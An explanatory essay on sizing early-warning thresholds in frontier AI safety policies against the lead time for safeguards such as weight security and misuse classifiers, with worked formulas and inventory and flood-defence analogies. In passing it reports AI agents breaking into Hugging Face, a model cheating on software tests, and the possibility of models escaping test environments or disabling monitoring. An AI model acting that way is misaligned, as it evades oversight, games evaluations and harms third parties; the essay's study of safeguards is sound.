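# Sizing AI warning margins by the time needed to build safeguards

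## Warning thresholds, safeguards and the time between them

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will handle the dangers of its most capable models. The company names the capabilities that worry it, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, describes how it will test for them, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Some companies also watch for a lower level of capability, as a sign that the dangerous one is near and that preparation should begin. How far below the dangerous level this warning should be set depends a good deal on how long the safeguards take to build.

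METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a policy by December 2025. Nine had defined capability thresholds, eleven had committed to protecting their models from theft, and all twelve had committed to measures against misuse of the models they release. Eight had named conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The dangers the policies cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

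Instead of capability, a company could tie its safeguards to the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, or to an estimate of the likely harm, which is closest to what people care about. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judged computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk and estimates of harm still too unreliable to decide by. They advised companies to settle how much risk they will accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Most companies do use capability thresholds, but these are awkward for early warning because they are defined by what a model can do, and engineers need to know how much time they have to build safeguards.

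### A model line that is learning to hack

Suppose a developer's models get better at breaking into computer systems with each release. The early models could explain a published software flaw. The current one can exploit such flaws in poorly defended networks, and the developer expects some later model to break into well-defended networks, such as a bank's or a power company's, without human guidance.

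OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines that last stage. A model has Critical cyber capability if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The level below, High, covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

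Suppose the developer in the example adopts the Critical definition as its *danger threshold*, the level of capability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. (Companies use different names for this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls it a "critical capability level".) The developer also sets a *warning threshold*, a lower level at which it starts preparing for the danger threshold. This might be the ability to carry out an attack on a moderately defended network from start to finish, with a specialist stepping in whenever the model gets stuck. The *margin* is the difference in capability between the two thresholds. Here, it is everything models still have to learn to attack harder targets without the specialist.

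*Notice* is the time a developer's successive models take to cross the margin. *Lead time* is the time from deciding to build a safeguard to having it working and tested. The developer sets the margin when it writes its policy, but the notice also depends on how fast its models improve. Google says it may test more often, or move its warning thresholds, if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. Models also improve in steps, and if a single release crosses the whole margin, the developer gets no notice.

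One level can be both a danger threshold and a warning for a higher level. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that has reached High, so High is a danger threshold. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI also treats High as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the research, operations and security it needs at Critical.

Measuring how close a model is to a threshold is difficult. OpenAI starts with automated tests, using scores set in advance to indicate a possible crossing, and can follow them with slower evaluations by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, so that the score approximates what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI still treats any single round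 of tests as a lower bound on capability, because someone may later find a better way to elicit it. A model that scores just below the warning threshold may therefore already be above it, and this kind of error reduces the margin even before models improve.

### Guarding the weights and guarding the running model

A warning sets off two kinds of preparation. The first is securing the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training that make up its abilities. The weights are a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model. Securing them means encrypting the file, reducing the number of people who can access it, forcing all use through software that returns answers but never the file, and, at the upper end, protecting the machines with guards and special hardware.

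The other kind is *deployment protections*, which limit what users, or the developer's own staff and AI agents, can do with a running model. In the hacking example, the developer would train the model to refuse an order to attack a power company. It would also add classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) and monitors to catch a customer who splits the attack into innocent-looking pieces. It might also check identities and give professional network defenders fuller access.

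These safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) listed what a thief needs beyond the weights to use a model without restrictions or monitoring: computing power to run it, and its architecture, which is harder to protect than the weights and which the thief may be able to infer from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. Google notes that anyone with the weights may also be able to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Someone who stole the hacking model would not have to get past a classifier and would have no account for the developer to close. The developer also could not take the weights back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in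 which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Conversely, perfect security around the file of a publicly sold model doesn't help if a customer can pay for access and ask the model for the attack.

Leaks of the know-how behind the models matter as well as theft of the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this know-how, some of which can be passed on in a brief conversation. Unlike someone who stole the weights, a rival with the know-how would still have to train a model.

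At the High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls during a model's development, but requires protections against misuse only before external release. At Critical, it requires both during development. A developer that is late with its misuse classifiers can delay the release until they are finished. Delaying the release does not secure weights already on the developer's servers, so a late warning is harder to make up for in security than in misuse protection.

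A model that can break into well-defended systems may also be able to break out of the isolated environment in which the developer tests it, or disable the monitoring. OpenAI gives this as a reason for requiring protections for large-scale internal use once a model reaches High capability, before any customer has access.

The security a model needs depends on who might try to steal its weights. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand.

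| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies; top cyber powers in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
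| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which such a state gives precedence |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that someone could "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected some of the work to take years.

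The choice of level therefore determines how much a developer must build. For a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, Google recommends what it calls level 2+, which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google concedes that states might want such a model, but argues that automated defence could soften the effects of a theft and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much. A developer that found this too optimistic and aimed for SL4 would have much more to build, and would need its warning correspondingly earlier.

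### When the warning comes too late

If a safeguard takes longer to build than the notice a warning gives, the model reaches the danger threshold before the safeguard is finished. The developer must then halt, restrict the model or continue without the safeguard.

Halting is the most clear-cut of these options and the most expensive. Researchers and machines sit idle while competitors continue, which gives everyone at the developer a reason to conclude that the model has not quite crossed the threshold. Restricting the model to a few users or cutting it off from the internet preserves some of its value and reduces the room for misuse, but its weights need as much protection as before. Continuing without new safeguards means running a stronger model behind defences that the developer built for a weaker one.

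OpenAI faced a version of this problem in August 2026. After a few days of tests, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, gave no end date for the pause. She said that staff could not proceed until the training runs met the standard, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By November, OpenAI was describing this as its general practice, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) of pausing training and holding back models "when we need more time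 to meet our safety standards".

The episode is good evidence that a model's capabilities can outpace its safeguards, but weaker evidence that an earlier warning would have prevented the stoppage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the new urgency to both the findings on Astra and a separate incident in July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls after the break-in whatever the tests on Astra had found.

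### The two jobs of a margin

Developers test in rounds, and models keep improving between them. Suppose the developer in the example tests a model, finds it short of the danger threshold and keeps training it. By the next round the model may have crossed the threshold while staff were using it behind the old safeguards. A low enough warning threshold prevents this, because any model that could cross the danger threshold before the next round will already have set off the warning in the present one. To do this, the margin has to cover the improvement possible in one *test interval*, the time, or the growth in capability, between two rounds. Google designs its "alert thresholds" for this purpose, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2024), had already committed to testing often enough that "we have notice" before a model reached a critical level.

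The margin must also leave time to build safeguards. A developer that could test without pause and knew within the hour when a model crossed the danger threshold would need hardly any margin to avoid being taken by surprise. But it would still learn of the crossing with no classifiers trained and the weights no safer than before. A developer that had every safeguard finished, tested and waiting would need a margin only to catch a crossing between tests. Industry has recognised the need for time to build in general terms. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, recommends setting thresholds in advance partly because weapons and cyber risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address.

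More frequent testing makes surprises less likely but does very little to speed up the construction of safeguards. A developer can learn sooner that it must rebuild a data centre, but the rebuilding takes just as long. The warning margin has to cover both the delay before a test detects the warning and the construction that follows, so any delay in detection leaves less time to build.

A very low warning threshold might take care of both, but it could also lead a developer to start too early and build the wrong safeguard. Google notes that developers cannot always anticipate which measures will suit models beyond the current frontier, and Koessler and colleagues also warn against locking in safety measures prematurely. This risk is greater for deployment protections, which developers have to fit to a particular capability and the ways people try to misuse it. It is smaller for the security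 of model weights, because thieves want the same sort of file whether the model is useful for hacking or biology, and in 2024 RAND published a list of measures for protecting such files. Starting early on weight security still means spending money and slowing research sooner.

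## Calculating how much notice a safeguard needs

The developer in the hacking example can find its warning threshold by counting back from the day a model reaches the danger threshold. The safeguard has to be finished and tested by that day, so construction must begin one lead time earlier. Construction also needs approval, which won't come until a test has shown that the safeguard is needed.

### Counting back from the danger threshold

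T is the test interval, L is the lead time, and D is the *decision delay*, the time between a test result and an authorised decision to act on it. During this delay, managers check the result and find the money.

Imagine that the developer tests its best model on 1 January and finds it just short of the warning threshold. On 2 January, after a little more training, the model passes the threshold. Nobody notices until the next round of tests on 1 April. Approval takes a month and construction takes eight, so the safeguard is ready on the following 1 January. By then the model has been above the warning threshold for twelve months. The notice the developer needs, N, is therefore

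N = T + D + L

which in this invented case is 3 + 1 + 8 = 12 months.

The developer should count the whole test interval because it can't know when in that interval the crossing will happen. If the crossing is equally likely on any day, the average wait for the next test is six weeks, but a developer that allowed only six weeks would be late half the time, even if everything else went to plan. T should also run from the start of one round of tests to the results of the next, since models keep improving during testing. If a developer tests each new model only once, its test interval is as long as the gap between its models.

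Turning months into capability requires a growth rate. If capability doubles every d months, it doubles N/d times during the notice and grows by a factor of 2^(N/d). A model that has just reached the warning threshold must not pass the danger threshold in that time, so

warning threshold = danger threshold × 2^(−N/d)

With a doubling time of six months, twelve months contain two doublings, so the warning threshold is 25% of the danger threshold. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. If the danger threshold corresponded to attacks that take a specialist 80 hours, the developer would start preparing when its models could manage 20-hour attacks.

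A margin that covered only the test interval would be much smaller. Three months is half a doubling, which puts the warning threshold at 71%, or attacks of about 57 hours. In the unlucky case above, the model would already be at the danger threshold at the April test, and the safeguard would be nine months late, after a month of decisions and eight months of construction. Even if the developer tested continuously, it would need nine months' notice and a warning threshold at 35%.

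The formula works only on a scale that grows at a steady percentage rate. If a score rises by a fixed number of points each month, the margin is that number times N. Neither calculation works well for the percentage of tasks solved on a benchmark, because that percentage flattens out as it nears 100%, and a quarter of such a score has no particular meaning.

Most danger thresholds call for several safeguards, and L is the lead time of the slowest one that the developer cannot do without. Suppose misuse classifiers take three months, identity checks take two, and a rebuilt system for storing the weights takes eight. Classifiers can't make up for unprotected weights, so L is eight months. Using the average of the three lead times would leave the weights exposed for nearly four months. If work on one safeguard can't start until another is finished, the developer has to add their lead times.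 It can leave out of the calculation any safeguard that has a quick substitute, such as keeping a risky feature switched off.

But the developer doesn't have to start all the work at once. Classifiers that take three months to build need only seven months' notice, so they can have their own warning threshold at about 45%. If work on them started at 25%, the developer would be designing them five months sooner than necessary, with less idea of what they will have to catch.

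### The same sum in a stockroom

Shops that count their stock at intervals have long had to solve this problem. *Inventory Basics* (Willems, 2001) compares a business that watches its stock continuously with one that counts it on fixed dates. The first can reorder when it has just enough left to last until the delivery. The second needs enough stock to cover the review period plus the lead time, because anything it doesn't order today must wait for the next count and then for the delivery.

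In a teaching example from NC State, a pharmacy sells about 20 bottles of a medicine a day. The vendor checks the shelf every 10 days and takes another 3 days to deliver. Sixty bottles would cover the delivery time, but the pharmacy needs 260 to cover the time between checks as well, plus some extra for unusually busy days. Caplice (2006) also added the review interval to the delivery time in *Inventory Management*, a lecture at MIT. With a two-week delivery time and a review every eight weeks, the stock had to cover expected demand of 2,500 units instead of 500.

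Growth in capability uses up a developer's margin as sales use up stock. The two businesses above wait much longer for the next count than for the delivery, so their bigger mistake would be to leave out the review period. For a developer that tests every three months and needs eight months to build a safeguard, leaving out the lead time would be by far the bigger mistake.

A business uses the periodic rule to decide what level to restock to at each count, whereas a developer uses a warning threshold to decide when to start building a safeguard. The period to cover is the same, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to what the planner knows. Willems assumed steady average demand, a reliable supplier and a delivery time known in advance. A shop also repeats the cycle many times, so it can learn from its own records how much sales vary, while a developer may build a particular safeguard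 only once. A shop that runs out of stock loses some sales, whereas a developer cannot take back stolen weights.

### A reserve for late work and faster models

Businesses carry *safety stock* in case demand is higher or deliveries are slower than expected. To decide how much, they multiply the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, by a safety factor. Willems gives a factor of 1.645 for a 95% chance of not running out, if the variation follows the bell-shaped normal distribution.

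A developer can treat its lead time the same way. If construction takes eight months on average with a standard deviation of three, the reserve is 1.645 × 3, or about five months. This raises the notice from 12 months to 17 and lowers the warning threshold from 25% to about 14%. Even then, the safeguard will be late one time in twenty. If the developer needs five safeguards whose delays are unrelated, each with a 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all five are ready is 77%.

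Bricker points out in *Reorder Point* that a long delivery time that never varies may be preferable to a shorter one that varies a lot. In the running example, a safeguard that always took ten months would need 14 months' notice, three fewer than the one that averages eight months. A developer choosing between a familiar design and a supposedly quicker new one should therefore consider how much each build time could vary, as well as its average.

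Growth may also be faster than planned. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles three times in twelve months, and the warning threshold falls to 12.5%, even without a reserve. A developer that had planned for doubling every six months and chosen 25% would get eight months' notice instead of the twelve it needed.

| Case | Doubling time | Notice needed | Warning threshold, as share of danger threshold | If the danger threshold is 80 hours |
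|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test interval only | 6 months | 3 months | 71% | 57 hours |
| Tests, decision and construction | 6 months | 12 months | 25% | 20 hours |
| With a reserve for late construction | 6 months | 17 months | 14% | 11 hours |
| Faster growth, no reserve | 4 months | 12 months | 12.5% | 10 hours |
| Faster growth and a reserve | 4 months | 17 months | 5% | 4 hours |

A 5% warning threshold is so low that the developer's models may well have passed it before anyone sets it. In that case, the calculation implies that the developer should start building the safeguard now.

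Bricker also gives a formula for combining the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of demand during the lead time equals the average lead time times the variance of demand per period, plus the square of average demand per period times the variance of the lead time. In the example, the full twelve months replace the lead time, and growth averages one-sixth of a doubling a month. If monthly growth has a standard deviation of 0.1 doublings, the formula gives a reserve of one full doubling, and the warning threshold falls to 12.5%.

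But the formula treats each month's growth as independent, so fast and slow months partly cancel out. In the example, the standard deviation over the year is only 0.35 doublings. A trend that was faster from the start than the developer believed is a bigger risk, because an error of 0.1 doublings in the same direction every month would add up to 1.2 over the year. It is probably safer to redo the calculation with the shortest doubling time the developer finds plausible.

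### Counting back on the Thames

London's flood planners have to start work on defences decades before they are needed. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, noted that the Thames Barrier and its associated defences took 30 years to plan and build after the floods of 1953. They also described the method behind Thames Estuary 2100, the long-term plan for the estuary's defences.

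The planners choose an indicator, such as sea level, and the value at which they will need a stronger defence. They estimate the lead time, which is how long the defence will take to plan and build. Then they extend the recorded trend to forecast when the indicator will reach that value, and subtract the lead time to get a "decision point". Because the forecast is uncertain, they also draw a band around it and use the band to set an earlier decision point. In one illustration, faster-rising water brings the decision to raise the downriver defences forward from 2030 to 2015.

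*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet, gives one of the plan's thresholds. It is based on the water level that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. When that level exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference height, the downstream defences need to be 0.3 or 0.6 metres higher, depending on location.

The largest decision is whether to upgrade or replace the Barrier itself. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the existing Barrier will stop giving the required protection against storm tides in about 2070. The agency intends to choose by 2040, which leaves 30 years for design, approval and construction. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option. If sea-level projections change, the agency may bring its deadlines forward, but the heights it requires will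 stay the same. Likewise, faster AI progress should bring forward the date a developer expects to reach its danger threshold, but should not change the threshold itself.

In *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Environment Agency moved the decision on the Barrier from 2050 to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval. It also raised the planning time for the downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The agency's planners have a long record of building flood defences, yet their first estimate was too short by a factor of two or three. A normal distribution, which treats early and late completion as equally likely, may therefore be too optimistic for a developer building a safeguard for the first time. If the eight months in the example turned out to be sixteen, the warning threshold would have had to be at 10%.

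Sea level rise is much easier to plan for than advances in a line of AI models, whose capabilities can jump with a new release. The sea rises slowly enough for the Environment Agency to rely on a ten-year monitoring review, which found that the rise had accelerated over the last few decades. The agency's planners also count back from a forecast instead of waiting for a measurement to cross a warning line, so they don't need to include the interval between reviews in their calculation. A developer could do the same if it had a forecast it trusted as much. However, a developer can stop training, whereas the agency cannot stop the sea from rising.

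Ramsbottom and Reeder warned that monitoring might show a change too late for a proper response, even though they were writing about water levels, which gauges can measure directly.

### Capability that the tests miss

Tests of AI models underestimate capability more often than they overestimate it. If a test detects only half of a model's capability, a warning threshold set at 25% on the test's scale triggers when real capability is at 50%. The developer loses one doubling, or six of its twelve months of notice. To recover those months, it must multiply the threshold by the share of capability its tests detect, which here lowers it to 12.5%.

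This allowance has to be separate from the reserve for late work. A test that misses half of a model's ability when run quarterly will also miss half when run monthly, and building safeguards faster won't make the test more accurate.

The error can be very large. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. Estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered none of the figures reliable. The range spans more than four and a half doublings, while the whole margin in the example is two, so no sensible allowance could cover it. A developer with such a result would need a better test and, until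 it had one, should assume that the model had passed the warning threshold.

Tests can also be too easy. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled a series of tests for increasingly severe dangers. Each test may miss a danger the model poses, and the model's estimated danger level is the most severe danger that any test detects. Once a model is a distance x past a threshold, the chance of detecting the crossing is 1 − e^(−kx), where k is the sensitivity of the tests just above the threshold.

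In an invented example, danger rose by one unit at each step. Sensitive tests detected that it had crossed the warning threshold after half a step on average, while tests with a quarter of the sensitivity took a step and a half. The weaker tests missed the crossing just under 10% of the time. When testing was much sparser from one unit above the threshold upward, they missed it 40% of the time. So a developer needs tests that are harder than its warning threshold, or it will detect the crossing late or miss it.

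Harder tests cost more, however. In METR's data, a task that took a human twice as long cost about twice as much to run. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated what happens when there is too little money for testing. It used METR's data on how success falls as tasks get longer, and its finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months, to project models' abilities at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030.

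In the simulation, a full evaluation included tasks that a model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. When the budget did not cover all of them, the testers dropped the hardest. Bova ran the simulation many times and recorded how often and how late the tests detected that models had crossed a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about twelve days.

He compared two ways of analyzing the results. METR's method fits a curve to the successes and failures and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The other method imitated common practice by adding up the success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. METR's method detected the crossing promptly even with a small budget. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late or, in a growing share of runs, not at all.

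The comparison favours METR's method, because Bova's simulated models succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the method fits. The simulated models also don't cheat, and the method can perform badly when a model does, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. The result for the weighted score is more worrying, since Bova designed that score to resemble how testers usually report results. Every missed round adds one test interval to the notice a developer needs. In the running example, one missed round raises the notice to 15 months and lowers the warning threshold to 18%.

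In 2026 testers were also short of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five. Several testing organisations have adopted a standard stating that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

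Similar complaints date back to at least 2025, when City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days, compared with six months for GPT-4. In July 2026, testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. One company wanted to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, but a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Some testers got no access before release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly did not receive new OpenAI and Anthropic models that September because the White House wanted American authorities to test them first.

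Rushing the tests barely reduces the notice a safeguard needs. The difference between four business days and 20 is just over three weeks, in which capability grows by about 9% if it doubles every six months. The longer test is worth the wait if it reveals more than 9% extra capability. These time limits apply to outsiders testing shortly before a release. A developer's own staff can start earlier and take longer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in July that outsiders should start earlier too, because a model can already do harm during training or internal tests.

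In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team will stay four months and Transluce, another testing group, six weeks. That is far longer than SecureBio had, but these first assessments concern models' alignment and the safeguards during training and internal use, so they will reveal little about how close a model is to a capability threshold.

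## What existing warning rules are designed to cover

Anthropic in 2023 and Google in 2024 were the first companies to put a number on the margin, and they based it on how far apart their tests were. Neither added to the margin to allow time for building safeguards. If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, they mainly planned to hold their models back until they had finished them.

### Margins measured in computing power

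In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A technique that halves the computing power needed to train a model counts as a doubling of effective compute. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (extra training of an existing model) and better tools.

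Companies train models in discrete sizes, and thorough tests take time, so a company that means to stop below a danger threshold can overshoot it. Anthropic therefore aimed to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would consider a model dangerous. It made this margin larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue during the tests.

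To convert these figures to time, suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Growth by a factor of x then takes 12 × ln(x) / ln(15) months, or about six months for 4x and eight months for 6x. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning threshold in one round of tests and has four times the effective compute by the next. It then reaches the danger threshold after growing by only another 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5x, which takes less than two months at this pace, or 2.2 months if effective compute grows ninefold a year.

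Anthropic's quarterly tests would help if growth were steady. At 15x a year, effective compute roughly doubles every three months, so a quarterly test would detect the crossing with about 3x growth, or five months, still to go. Within a single training run, though, compute accumulates much faster. If a run takes a model to six times the effective compute of its predecessor and the machines work at a constant rate, going from 4x to 6x takes the last third of the run, or one month of a three-month run.

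The developer in the hacking example needs a month to decide and eight months to build. If it tested at every 4x, it would need a margin of about 30x, which is 4x for the test interval multiplied by 7.6x for the nine months that follow.

In its 2024 framework, Google chose to test models after every 6x increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. It set the warning margin at the same size, using tests it was confident a model would pass before coming that close to a critical level. A model that just missed the warning threshold in one round could therefore be at the danger threshold by the next, with no advance warning. Google estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, so one step up in size could use up the whole margin.

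Both companies had a plan in case their safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would pause training and check whether the warning was a false alarm. If it was genuine, training would resume only after Anthropic had defined the next tier of safeguards and put that tier's security measures in place. If a model had already passed the danger threshold during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a long pause. Google's plan was less definite. Google would pause development or deployment, or add other measures, such as more precise tests, to keep the model below the critical level until its security was ready.

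If a developer has firmly committed to pause, a short warning margin costs money but need not make anyone less safe, because the developer keeps its model just below the danger threshold until the safeguards are ready. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains an unconditional commitment to pause, so the next model may go ahead even if a safeguard is late. The length of the warning therefore matters more than it did in 2023.

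Anthropic also started some safeguard work without waiting for a warning. When it published the 2023 policy, it was already preparing the next tier of safeguards, which it expected to need "substantial effort, investment, and planning". It promised to define the tests for each further tier before training models in the tier below. Starting this early is better than waiting for a warning, whatever its margin, but it depended on someone at the company judging that the work would be needed soon. Anthropic made forecasts before each training run, but only to inform executives and the board.

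### Why Anthropic gave up its number

Anthropic dropped the 6x margin in October 2024. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one risk area had never been designed to establish that margin. Its techniques could not predict margins with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

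In the 2026 policy's changelog, Anthropic gives the more general reason that the science of testing was not mature enough to confidently predict the precise margin a model needs. Anthropic had also found that detailed methods went out of date as research advanced. Quarterly testing had led its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, so it lengthened the interval to six months. At 15x a year, effective compute grows by 3.9x in six months, so the new time limit is almost equivalent to the 4x limit that Anthropic kept alongside it.

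These are good reasons to distrust the figure of six, but weaker reasons for having no figure at all. A margin that the tests cannot verify may reassure people without protecting them, as seems to have happened in that one area. But a developer unsure how far a model is from a danger threshold would normally allow a larger margin. It can also estimate how long its own engineers will take, even if it is uncertain about its models. Anthropic, for example, might not know how much effective compute separates a model from a dangerous capability, yet still know roughly how many months it needs to rebuild its weight storage. It could publish that estimate and revise it if the work ran late.

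The 2024 version replaced the 6x margin with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Staff also had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The same version introduced a "checkpoint" for models that could work autonomously. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. This warning threshold's stated purpose includes building safeguards, but Anthropic did not attach a number of months to it.

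### Anthropic's roadmap

The thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy do not include the checkpoint. They cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy states no margin below any of these thresholds.

Forecasts do count toward Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if it were to ["observe or expect"](S5) a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automation.

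In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace. At that rate, a 6x margin would last less than five months. Anthropic adds that it may be sensible to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger lighter versions of the same safeguards, but the July policy does not set any.

Preparation instead follows Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, some with dates. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Unlike a warning threshold, a roadmap lets engineers start without waiting for a test result or for someone to act on it, so the calculation can leave out the test interval and most of the decision delay. But London's flood planners count back from the date the city will need a defence, whereas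 Anthropic describes its goals as "ambitious, yet achievable", which is a judgement about what its staff can finish. Anthropic could therefore meet a goal too late for the model that needs it.

Anthropic has also brought some work forward because it could not measure a threshold well. Under its earlier policy, once a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic had already decided at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write sabotage risk reports for every clearly more capable frontier model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold. That is a sensible way to handle an unclear warning, though a report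 is far easier to bring forward than a hardened data centre.

### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows a forecast to trigger safeguards. Its requirement for protections during development covers models that have reached Critical capability and those OpenAI has "forecasted to reach" it. This could in principle provide as much notice as any safeguard needs, but the actual notice depends on how far ahead OpenAI looks and how sure it must be before it acts, which the clause doesn't specify.

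OpenAI had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Its finding on Astra came from testing a model it had already built. If it had made a forecast from Sol's results, it could have started work on safeguards a generation earlier.

The framework has two indicators of Critical capability in AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is a model that does research at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is that OpenAI produces new generations of models five times as fast as before, for several months. Critics say that the leading indicator can't be measured, because the framework gives no benchmark or method for it, and that both indicators come too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's models will have made what used to be 30 months of progress before the lagging indicator is met.

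The complaint about measurement is hard to answer. The complaint about lateness is less damaging, since OpenAI also uses High as a milestone in preparing for Critical. That milestone is the closest the framework comes to a warning threshold based on the time needed to build safeguards. However, it applies to self-improvement, and the first model to bring OpenAI close to Critical did so in hacking.

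OpenAI announced in August 2026, after the finding on Astra, that it would rewrite the framework containing these rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Google's alerts

Google's alert thresholds still include a margin to cover the time until the next full assessment, but its framework of April 2026 no longer puts a number on that margin or spaces the assessments by effective compute or by the calendar. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if they have improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. In between, it makes lighter checks on versions that have finished post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. The margin therefore has to cover a gap between full assessments that may be long or short.

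When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will focus on safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure a way to postpone work on safeguards.

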